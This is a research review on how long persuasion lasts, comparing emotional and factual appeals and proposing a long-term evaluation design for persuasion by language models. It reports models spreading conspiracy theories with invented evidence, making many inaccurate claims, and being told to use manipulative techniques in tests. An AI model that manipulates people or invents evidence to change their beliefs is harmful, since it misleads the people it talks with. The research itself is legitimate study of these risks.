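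The 83% of the effect that remained for personal conversations can't be compared directly with the 50% for opinion pieces, because the 83% is measured from an effect that had already lasted six weeks. If Coppock and colleagues had first measured the effect of opinion pieces on day 10, they would have found that nearly all of it remained on day 30. The 83% is also imprecise, because each of the two estimates behind it is barely distinguishable from zero.

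Even if the studies had all measured opinions at the same intervals, the table couldn't show whether emotional or analytic persuasion lasts longer. People were paid to read the opinion pieces, which they did alone for three minutes, while canvassers talked for ten minutes with voters who had opened their doors and already joined a survey panel. Opinions about tax may also fade at a different rate from feelings about a group of people, whatever the message. The largest difference in the table is between the tuition and apheresis messages, both of which were written and gave reasons. This suggests that the topic can matter more than the kind of appeal.

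### Arguments with and without stories

A fair comparison would randomise the kind of message on a single issue. The first experiment in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) comes closest. Canvassers spoke to voters about unauthorised immigrants. Some gave only arguments, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or on opinions about immigration policy. The conversations with stories reduced prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

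For a campaign choosing between these two scripts, this is strong evidence for the one with stories. It also contradicts the simple view that argument works better, since the conversation that relied on argument alone had no measurable effect months later. But it doesn't show that change produced by argument fades faster, because the arguments produced no change in the first place.

The experiment also didn't compare emotional with analytic persuasion, because the more effective conversations contained both. Adding stories changed how the canvasser treated the voter as well as what the voter heard. People who expect a stranger to lecture them may listen to arguments only after the stranger has listened to them. None of the political experiments described here compares an argument and a moving story that are equally persuasive at first and then measures both effects again later.

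The effect on prejudice against immigrants was durable but small. At 0.08 standard deviations, it was less than a third of what remained of the opinion pieces' effect after a month. That doesn't mean an article would have reduced this prejudice more.

### When the other side gets a turn

Political campaigns rarely leave a message unanswered, and the timing of the answer affects which message has more influence. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people received competing messages either together or at different times. Messages received together cancelled each other out. When the messages were days or weeks apart, the latest one influenced most people more because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

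People who thought carefully about the first message and formed an opinion as they received it were an exception. They tended to keep that opinion and give the later message less weight. This fits the elaboration likelihood model's claim that thought makes attitudes more resistant to change. It also means a campaign can't count on an advantage from speaking second among people who follow an issue closely.

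An opposing claim can appear to cancel a persuasive message completely. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people in which a message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by about 20 percentage points. The increase vanished when they also saw a misleading claim that no consensus exists. But people who saw only the misleading claim lowered their estimates by 9 points, so the consensus message still made a difference of about 9 points among people exposed to the claim. The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show how long any of these effects would last.

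The same problem arises in interpreting the climate news experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. Sceptical opinion articles weakened the effect of science coverage, and Porter told GW Today that they "all but eliminated" it. The accuracy of people's beliefs at the end is the relevant measure of whether the public becomes better informed, but finding out whether the science coverage still helped requires comparing people who saw both kinds of article with people who saw only the sceptical ones.

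In their six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla showed both groups a real campaign advertisement that used stereotypes about transgender people. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the group that had the conversation remained 0.40 points ahead. By the three-month survey, both groups had returned to roughly their level of support before the advertisement. The conversation's effect therefore lasted despite an emotional attack. However, people saw the advertisement only once, and a real campaign would show it for weeks.

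Experiments that present only one side can make persuasion look more durable than it would be if the other side replied. One reason half of the opinion pieces' effect lasted a month may be that no one argued with readers about topics such as Amtrak.

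## How much belief change remains after conversations with language models

A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes replies to whatever a person types. Arguing with one about wolves is partly like reading an opinion piece and partly like having a doorstep conversation, because the model can supply facts faster than a resident can read them and can also answer her particular objections. Researchers have often measured how far such conversations change people's minds on the day, but few have gone back to the same people later. The results of those follow-ups range from no apparent fading after two months to the loss of most of the effect within ten months.

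### Facts, stories and listening

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasive strategies in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. The treatment group then had a text conversation, about nine minutes long on average, with a model that argued for one side. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again.

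The researchers gave the model one of eight sets of instructions at random. In the information version, they told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. In other versions, they asked it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the person's views before arguing, as deep canvassers do. In a basic version, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

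Conversations using the information instructions moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic version. The next-best strategy was 1.37 points more persuasive than the basic version. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive than giving the model no strategy.

None of the eight strategies simply aimed to evoke feeling, so this result doesn't clearly show that analytic messages work better than emotional ones. Storytelling and moral reframing come closest, but a model can tell a story or appeal to fairness without stirring emotion.

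The poor result for deep canvassing is surprising because, in the doorstep conversations about immigration, arguments had no detectable effect unless the canvassers also exchanged stories. The number of facts may explain some of the difference. The most persuasive model in the experiments, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it had the information instructions and fewer than 10 otherwise. A canvasser couldn't make that many claims in a few minutes, and neither could a model that spends its first few turns asking questions.

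Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be very weak or nearly perfect. The strategies also differed in ways other than their number of claims. When that version of GPT-4o was given the information instructions, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

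### What was left after a month

The researchers surveyed people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. In conversations about ten selected issues, 36% of the immediate effect remained. In a second set of conversations, which covered hundreds of issues, 42% remained.

The article's main text gives these shares for GPT-4o conversations as a whole, not for each strategy, so it ranks the strategies only by their immediate effects. A modest difference in how quickly those effects fade could change the ranking. For example, if the basic conversations kept 42% of their 8.34 points, they would have 3.5 points left, and the information conversations would fall behind if they kept less than 33% of theirs. In the reviews experiment, the shares that remained for stories and statistics differed by far more than that after a single day. It is therefore not yet known whether a factual conversation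 with a model has a more lasting effect than a moving one.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about the more personal kind of conversation. The researchers tried to persuade Americans that unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They told a chatbot to listen, show compassion, build rapport by being vulnerable, and answer objections. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The control group watched an unrelated video.

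The researchers measured support on a five-point scale straight away and again five weeks later:

| | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |

The two immediate effects were almost the same size, so we can fairly compare the shares that remained. Neither message's effect lasted noticeably better than the other's. The teacher's story kept more than half its effect for five weeks on an issue that Americans hear about constantly, so the effects of personal appeals can evidently last longer than a few days. But nobody in the experiment received only facts and figures, so it can't show whether facts would have done better or worse.

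The chatbot's 57%, compared with 36% to 42% for GPT-4o, is weak evidence that belief change from rapport lasts longer, because the studies differed in country, issue, model and scale. The 57% is also imprecise, since the standard errors imply a margin of roughly 19 percentage points either way, enough to include 42%.

The chatbot told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to belief change, either immediately after the conversation or five weeks later. If participants had relied on the messenger's identity as a cue, the two groups should have differed at least immediately afterward.

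### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared language models with human persuaders, including ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The conversations covered ten UK policy issues, and participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

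In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. For the attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered, between 5 and 10 months after their conversation. The table shows the effects on these people, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | 95% interval | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 11.0 | 14% |
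| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 6.9 | 5% |

The models' effect lost more points than the humans' did, but it was still larger at the end, by a statistically significant 1.5 points. The humans' effect was no longer detectable. The models' effect in the first survey was almost seven times as large as it was months later.

These results call for some caution because the researchers did not preregister the follow-up. However, they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, and people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with a model or a human.

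All the models in these attitude experiments used the information strategy, so the follow-up can't compare factual with emotional models. The human persuaders chose their own approach. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. The models also wrote far more and replied far faster than the humans, so the table may not mean that facts outlast stories. The human conversations that relied on facts were about as persuasive at first as the others.

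### Whether rapid persuasion is shallow

The models' effect on attitudes kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the human debaters' did, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it might have been expected to fade faster. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. People talking with a model may therefore have had less opportunity to examine each claim and think of objections, and attitude change based on less thorough evaluation may be less persistent.

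This would be an interesting failure of the elaboration likelihood model if people had thought less, but the evidence on whether they did is ambiguous. Participants could still read fast replies slowly, since they had up to four minutes for each one before the conversation ended automatically. They also said they had learned more from a model writing at full speed than from one that the researchers had slowed down. But they may have felt well informed without scrutinising the arguments. Their suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

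Believing a false claim doesn't prove that someone didn't think about it, since a person can carefully consider a false statistic about hospital waiting times and have no way to know it is false. Only a comparison of how people respond to strong and weak arguments could show how closely they examined the arguments.

The persistence postulate also doesn't apply to this comparison, because it is about two groups whose attitudes changed by the same amount, and the models initially changed attitudes by nearly twice as much as the humans did. The retained shares are too imprecise to show which effect faded faster. Ignoring the uncertainty in the immediate effects, the intervals are compatible with a retained share of 3% to 26% for the models and −15% to 26% for the humans.

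The researchers also use the follow-up, more convincingly, to argue that participants weren't just trying to please them. Someone who moves a slider to please an experimenter has little reason to give a similar answer ten months later. At least some of the people who talked with the models must have changed their minds, though the average change that remained was small.

### What a large number of claims might leave behind

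The number of claims seems to account for much of the models' initial advantage over humans. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the length and speed of debaters' writing, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Their effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per lost claim, to the level of debaters who had trained against the AI.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Training led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, but this didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The increase implies that they ended up making between four and five claims, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed-down model that made 12. Debaters may choose better claims or fit them better to the conversation.

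The researchers suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging each one.

These explanations lead to different expectations about retention. If people were impressed by the number of claims, that number was a peripheral cue, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that their new attitudes will be short-lived. If one argument convinced them, they only have to remember that argument or the conclusion they drew from it. Research on memory gives another reason to expect fading, because thirty-seven claims about the same policy may resemble each other as much as the statistics in the reviews experiment did, and a later question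 might not remind people of any of them.

The September survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the 14% average doesn't show how much of the change each person kept. Asking people what they remembered from the conversation, as Graeber and colleagues did, would help.

### Conspiracy beliefs that did not return

The results on conspiracy theories look very different. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model used evidence to answer each person's reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone who started at 80 out of 100 down to 64. According to a passage that Nieman Lab quotes from the article, the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

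The exact figures may need revision, because the archive page *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* has included files labelled as correction data since 29 September 2026. The page gives 2,044 believers for the main analyses. Unless the correction changes it substantially, the result contrasts sharply with the one for political attitudes, where GPT-4o's effect shrank by more than half in half the time.

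One possible reason is that the model responded to each person's own reasons for the belief. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was not compelling or tailored enough. If a man thinks the flag's apparent waving shows that the government faked the moon landing, and he learns why it moves, he needs another reason to return to his old belief. But someone who hears a good argument for a new tax may accept it and still have all his old reasons for opposing taxes.

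Later messages may matter too, as they may have for the articles about climate science. Most people can go two months without hearing about a moon landing, but they will hear about taxes or immigration from politicians, newspapers and friends. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a model answer people's own reasons for a view on tax, then test whether the effect lasts longer than that of a general argument.

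### Whether the facts or the manner did the work

A chatbot that corrects a conspiracy theory can also be patient and polite, which could have made people more willing to change their minds. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied features of the conversation across eight groups with 1,297 participants. Belief still fell under most of these changes. The title implies that the facts changed people's minds more than the model's manner did.

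It also mattered little whether people thought the messenger was a human or a machine. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that the conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a person. The change therefore doesn't seem to require special trust in machines, and the facts may well be enough to produce it.

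Rapport could help a belief change last even if it doesn't make the change larger at first, as imagined details did for the effect of a statistic in the reviews experiment. A friendly conversation might be easier to remember than a cold list of facts, or leave people more willing to think about it afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to measure belief again some time after both kinds of conversation.

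### Persuading people to believe conspiracy theories

Models can also use factual-sounding arguments to spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then told a model to argue either for it or against it. In the first three experiments, this moved belief by the following number of points on a 100-point scale:

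| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the model was free to invent evidence, it could increase belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could reduce it. Telling the model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting the theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. But even then it increased belief somewhat, by choosing true facts that gave a misleading impression.

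The immediate effects were similar on average, but in the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The debunked group therefore included more people who had nearly abandoned the theory, while the other group included more who had become slightly less sceptical. These two kinds of change might fade at different rates.

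The study doesn't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them in the same session. A second conversation rebutted the model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. A thorough, immediate correction evidently reversed the new beliefs easily.

Researchers could usefully measure the same people's beliefs again a month later. These people heard the persuasive message before the reasons to doubt it, and Pratkanis and colleagues found that a discredited message could regain influence when presented in that order. People may well remember a detailed rebuttal longer than a short note from an editor, but if they forget it sooner than the original arguments, their belief could rise again. A follow-up would also protect participants, because researchers could repeat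 the correction if necessary.

### Emotional appeals and immediate action

Costello and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with language models changed support for presidential candidates. If such a conversation takes place just before an election, its effect, like that of Hartmann's leaflets, only has to last until polling day to influence votes.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions about subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, the researchers randomly assigned eight strategies. In one, which they called emotional activation, the model used vivid images and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage.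 In another, it presented facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue.

The factual strategy was the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at getting signatures. It raised the proportion who signed by 16.2 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The best single strategy, helping people plan when and how they would act, raised it by 21.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Judging by its rank, emotional activation raised it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so its advantage over facts could be negligible or as large as about 4 points.

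The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Someone who signs because a model has made her angry about conditions on pig farms may have had the same opinion of pig farming all along. Her signature stays on the petition after the anger has gone, but it can't be used to measure how long emotional persuasion lasts.

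Asking people to repeat an action later is a better test of whether persuasion lasts. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking with a model increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking with professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 about four and a half months later and asked again, they could no longer detect either effect.

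That model had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, but people rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions as well as for giving them information. They rated it higher on everything the researchers asked about, so these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling that it had been convincing. A model told to use facts can still stir emotions, particularly when the facts are about children in danger.

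In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) measured emotional content in the messages themselves and found that it had no significant effect on persuasion. But a model may use more emotional language when the person or topic makes persuasion harder, which could hide a real effect. The petition experiment avoided this problem by assigning the strategies at random. It also came close to the comparison that the everyday assumption requires, since it tested emotional and factual conversations on the same issues and measured attitudes as well as signatures. However, it took all its measurements in a single session, so it could not show whether the changes lasted.

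## How to design a persuasion evaluation that measures retention

Like the petition experiment, most evaluations of persuasion by language models take their last measurement before participants leave. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models with human persuaders. They found no significant difference overall, and they note that most existing studies use one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message. (One of the seven, by Chen and colleagues, did question people again after five weeks.)

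Hölbling and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and measure how a message persuades as well as how much. Their comparison can't separate the effects of emotion and argument, because people in the studies it covered tended to write more vivid and emotional messages, while models tended to write more analytical ones. An evaluation has to vary the kind of message while keeping the persuader the same.

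### What current evaluations measure

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion on a policy, an investment or a health supplement, discussed it with the model or read a set of cards, and rated it again. They could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers debriefed them straight away, so the results can't show whether any change in opinion would have lasted until the next day.

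UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has gone further. In its persuasion experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained models on persuasion data that Anthropic released in 2024, scoring each argument by the reader's final rating minus the initial one. Training a model on such a score rewards whatever moves people within minutes, even if the effect is gone by the next day. In their experiment, though, training on preferences derived from the score had no detectable additional effect. They call durability a key issue, but they too measured attitudes only before and after their 835 participants read the texts.

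The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes seven points, on subjects such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and alignment. None reports how much the model changes people's opinions, on the same day or later. The card scores how well the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18, but this evaluation tests the model's replies and doesn't follow up with teenagers.

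A small academic study shows that adding follow-ups isn't enough to measure retention. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) measured 120 people immediately, after a day and after a week. Each person encountered every type of manipulation over twelve tasks, so nobody could trace a later change in their trust in AI to one type. The main index also combines compliance and trust with emotional reactivity, so an emotional message can raise it just by making people emotional. After a week, the persistence index was 0.57 for emotional messages, but it was also 0.32 for neutral ones, which contained no manipulation whose effect could persist. A simple difference in attitude between two groups would be much easier to interpret.

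### Why a model can't stand in for the participants

Evaluators may have one model rate another's messages, or play the person being persuaded, because following people for months is slow and expensive. Ratings can show what a message contains, but they poorly predict even its immediate effect. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative techniques, an automated judge found them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though the model may have used them more on people who were resisting.

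Simulated participants may not respond as real people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared them with real people whose beliefs they recorded after every message from GPT-5. An ordinary model playing a participant scored 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, while real people scored 80. A simulator that kept track of related beliefs scored 81.3, but this result is less convincing because another language model did the scoring. The choice of simulator also affected which persuader came out best.

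Even a perfect score would cover only a few minutes of conversation. A simulated resident doesn't sleep, forget the loss figures or argue with her neighbour about wolves. A programmer can add forgetting, but then the share of the belief change that lasts depends on the rate the programmer chose. Simulations are useful for finding prompts that don't work before real people see them, but they can't establish how long real people stay persuaded.

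### Four conversations on the same issue

The closest existing design is in a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), in which GPT-3.5 argued for a legal market in kidneys using emotion, a story, benefits to society or moral duty. The first survey had 632 participants, and follow-ups came after 1, 7 and 18 weeks. All four approaches worked at first, but only the story still had a detectable effect at seven weeks. That doesn't show that the story's effect lasts longer, which would take a direct comparison between the groups, because two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

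A better test of the everyday assumption would randomly assign people to one of four conversations with the same model. Suppose the issue is a plan to bring back wolves, which the model argues against. In the emotional conversation, it describes what shepherds found on the hill and encourages the participant to imagine it. In the analytic one, it presents losses, fencing costs and the compensation rules. The combined conversation does both, and the non-persuasive one is about an unrelated topic such as cooking. A model suits this task because, as Argyle et al. (2025) point out, it can vary its arguments while keeping its tone, style and format consistent, much like a well-trained actor in a laboratory experiment.

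The conversation that combines emotional and analytic persuasion tests whether adding feeling to reasons changes how much of the belief change remains after three months. At a fixed length, it can include only about half as much of each, so it may do badly for that reason alone. Doubling its length would fix that but give the model more time to persuade. Equal length is the better default because a campaign can use the results to decide how to use the ten minutes it has.

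Giving the control group an unrelated conversation avoids the problems of two other designs. Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with cards that also argued for one side, which measures what a conversation adds to static text but not the full effect of either. Sheen's control group wrote a paragraph defending their own view, which controls for the effect of thinking about the issue but might also strengthen their old opinion.

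The side the model argues can also affect the measured change. Moore and colleagues had the model argue against whichever side a person started on. Someone whose usual answer is 55 out of 100 may happen to answer 65 one day. If the model argues against her and she answers 55 afterwards, she appears to have moved 10 points, even if the argument had no effect. Researchers should therefore score the control group the same way, as movement away from each person's starting side, or choose the model's side at random.

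Finally, the evaluation should cover several issues, perhaps ten, because a single issue such as wolves might happen to have moving stories and dull statistics. The issues should include some that people have never heard of and some that they hear about every week. In the DeepMind studies, results from finance, health and public policy didn't predict each other, and participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US. Retention may vary just as much across topics and countries.

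### Matching the conversations, and the problem of counting claims

If the analytic model writes twice as much as the emotional one, researchers can't tell whether the reasons or the extra reading time caused a difference in belief change. Sheen limited each message to 100 words, but one model could still write 40 words and another 95. It is safer to set a narrow word range, a fixed number of turns and the same delay before each reply, then check the transcripts.

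Accuracy is harder to match between the emotional and analytic conditions because telling a model to use many facts can make it invent some, as happened in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Researchers can give the model a checked list of facts and forbid it to go beyond them. Invented stories are as false as invented statistics, so the emotional model needs real testimony and the same restriction.

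Researchers can't treat the number of claims quite like length, because giving many facts is part of what makes a message analytic. Limiting the analytic model to three claims weakens it, but if it makes thirty, researchers can't tell whether a difference in retention comes from the absence of feeling or the amount of information.

Adjusting afterwards for the number of claims doesn't help. People who ask more questions will get more claims, and they probably differ from other people in interest and memory, so the adjustment would compare different kinds of people.

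The practical answer is to run two versions of the experiment. In one, each model argues in its natural style, which tells a campaign or a regulator which kind of conversation has the larger effect after three months. In the other, both models use the same facts and only the telling differs. For example, with invented facts:

| Analytic wording | Emotional wording |
|---|---|
| On 4 March, a farm by the reservoir lost eleven ewes to wolves. | On 4 March, a shepherd by the reservoir found eleven of her ewes torn open by wolves. |
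| A wolf-proof fence would cost that farm £9,000, more than it earns in a year. | To pay £9,000 for a wolf-proof fence, she would have to give up more than a year's earnings, and she is frightened of losing the farm. |

Both columns include the date, place and price because concrete detail can help people remember even an unemotional message. The two versions still don't match perfectly, since only the emotional one mentions the shepherd, and her fear is arguably another fact. A fairer analytic version might mention her too, without dwelling on how she feels.

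The controlled version should also produce similar immediate effects in the emotional and analytic groups. Otherwise, a difference in retained share might reflect the size of the initial change. Researchers can adjust the wording in same-day pilot tests until the effects are close. They shouldn't run the main experiment and then select people who changed equally, because those people may differ in other ways.

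### Checking what people felt and thought

Instructing an AI to be moving doesn't guarantee that it will move anyone. Sheen asked participants whether the AI had used emotion, told a story or tried to argue rationally. That is worth asking, but a participant can recognise an appeal to pity and feel only irritation. Participants should also rate how sad, afraid, angry or hopeful they felt during the conversation.

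Everyone, including the control group, should answer the same questions. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations about relationships, did this for personalisation and found that people rated two personalised versions of a model as more personal than an ordinary one, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. Researchers should also look for a contrast between ratings. If people rate the emotional model as both more moving and more informative, they may just have liked it more.

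Researchers can measure elaboration by asking people to list the thoughts they had during the conversation. Coders who don't know which conversation each person had then mark each thought as favourable or unfavourable, and as about wolves or something else, such as the chatbot's politeness. Researchers can also give some people deliberately weak arguments, as in the standard test of the elaboration likelihood model.

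The evaluation needs a separate measure of how much the new attitude rests on feelings and how much on beliefs. Researchers can use one set of questions about how wolves make a person feel and another about what she thinks wolves would do to the district. They could instead use the adjectives that Rocklage and Fazio used.

These checks can affect retention. Someone who lists her reasons for opposing wolves has just rehearsed them, which may help her remember them three months later. It is safest to give the longer checks to a separate random group that has the same conversations but no follow-up, although researchers then can't connect a person's thoughts with how long her own opinion lasted.

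### When to ask again

A sensible schedule has one immediate measurement and four later ones:

| Time | Reason |
|---|---|
| A few minutes | It gives the immediate effect, without which there is no retained share. |
| One day | Most of the feeling should have passed. Statistics in the reviews experiment had already lost most of their effect by then. |
| One week | It helps to tell a sudden drop from a steady decline, and people have had time to discuss the issue. |
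| One month | It allows a comparison with the GPT-4o follow-up, and shows whether the effect has levelled off as it did for opinion pieces. |
| Three months or more | Old opinions and news have had time to pull people back, and many campaigns and public decisions take about this long. |

The gaps between follow-up surveys should grow over time because persuasion often fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Monthly surveys would miss the rapid early fading. At each follow-up, researchers should also ask how people feel about the issue, to check whether the original feeling has gone.

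Even the immediate measurement needs a fixed time. When Moore and colleagues asked for people's beliefs after every message, about half of the participants hardly moved. The rest moved a lot early on, then drifted partly back before the conversation ended. Using this second group's peak as the immediate effect would give a smaller retained share than using their last answer. Sheen had people fill in short questionnaires about personality and decision-making before they rated their attitude again. A break like that gives the strongest feelings a few minutes to subside.

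### Asking each person only once

Asking people about wolves makes them think about the subject, which can affect their later answers. A resident who answers 70 after the conversation may remember that number and repeat it a week later to be consistent, or she may start reading about wolves because she keeps getting surveys about them.

Asking the same question repeatedly can make persuasion look more durable, even when a control group answers the same surveys. The control group may repeat its old answers while the persuaded group repeats its new ones, which would preserve the difference between them. Sheen's results could have this problem, because participants answered the same question up to five times.

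The solution is to assign each person at random to one conversation and one measurement time. Four conversations and five times make twenty groups. Someone in the three-month group doesn't rate the plan right after talking with the model, so she has no recent answer to repeat. Researchers can get her starting opinion from an earlier survey that asks about wolves among many other topics, so that wolves don't stand out. The later survey should also cover several topics, and it shouldn't mention the conversation until she has given her opinion.

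Questioning each person only once takes far more participants than questioning the same people repeatedly, and it can't show whether a quarter of them kept the whole change or all of them kept a quarter of it. Adding a smaller group that answers every time helps with both problems. Suppose the effect after three months is 6 points in that group and 4 points among people who answered once. Repeated questioning would then seem to account for the 2-point difference, although some or all of it could be due to chance.

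### What else to ask, and in what order

The attitude question has to come first at every follow-up, because almost anything else might remind people of the arguments. The next item should give them a chance to act, such as signing a petition. Akbulut and colleagues showed people only a petition that agreed with their final opinion. After a delay, it would be better to offer petitions on both sides, so that people who have returned to their original view can sign the one that supports it.

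Organisations and products also have to be real. The DeepMind researchers invented the civic groups that supposedly ran the petitions and prevented participants from leaving the browser window to look them up, which would be impossible over three months. It is also best to offer each person the action only once, since someone who signed on the first day may keep her opinion partly because she signed.

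After that, researchers can ask what people remember, first in their own words and then by showing them a list of arguments, including some the model never used. They should ask separately how vivid the memory is. In Sheen's second study, people with vivid memories of the conversation had changed their attitudes more in the intended direction, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This could mean vividness preserves attitudes, or that people who were impressed by the conversation remember it as vivid.

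People should also report what they have since read, heard and discussed about the issue. These answers should be used to interpret the results, not to exclude anyone. If the shepherds' stories led residents to talk to their neighbours, and those talks helped their changed opinions last, the talks are part of how the emotional conversation had a lasting effect.

The last step is a test of resistance, in which a random half of every group, including the control group, reads a message in favour of wolves and rates the plan again. Some should get an emotional message and others an analytic one, because an attitude may resist one kind but not the other. With twenty groups, this leaves few people in each subgroup, so a smaller project might run the test only at one month.

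### More than one conversation

People who use a chatbot every day may hear the same view from it many times, and the effect of a single conversation may be a poor predictor of the effect of that repetition. Asif and colleagues found that people recovered 28% more slowly on average after three or more manipulative interactions. Their small sample and indirect measures make this weak evidence, but it is reason enough to test the effect of repetition.

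In *Tailored to you*, many of the changes appeared with both ordinary and personalised models. Repeated conversation may have caused them, as the paper suggests, but so might anything else that changed over the same period. The group that has several persuasive conversations therefore needs a comparison group that has the same number of neutral ones.

Comparing repeated conversations with a single one can also be misleading if one group has more time to forget. Suppose one group talks about wolves every week for four weeks and another only in the first week. If both are surveyed a month after the fourth week, the second group has had three extra weeks to forget. Researchers can avoid this by giving the second group three weekly conversations about cooking and then one about wolves in the fourth week. Both groups then talk with the model four times and last discuss wolves in the same week.

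Researchers also have to decide whether the model repeats its arguments or brings new ones, because repetition may help people remember a point while new arguments give them more reasons. It makes sense to begin with repetition and switch off the model's memory of earlier conversations. With memory on, the model may adapt to each person, and people who have several conversations will then differ from those who have fewer in personalisation as well as in the number of conversations.

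### Debriefing without erasing the result

Researchers who mislead people usually have to tell them so afterwards. DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to complete a quiz on it. This debriefing protects people well, but it would keep a follow-up from measuring how long the original persuasion lasted. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a corrective conversation left belief below its starting point, so a survey a month later would have measured mostly the effect of the correction.

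If researchers wait three months to debrief a participant, however, she may spend that time believing something false. She might repeat it to friends, or vote or buy something because of it. She might also ignore the final survey and never get the explanation.

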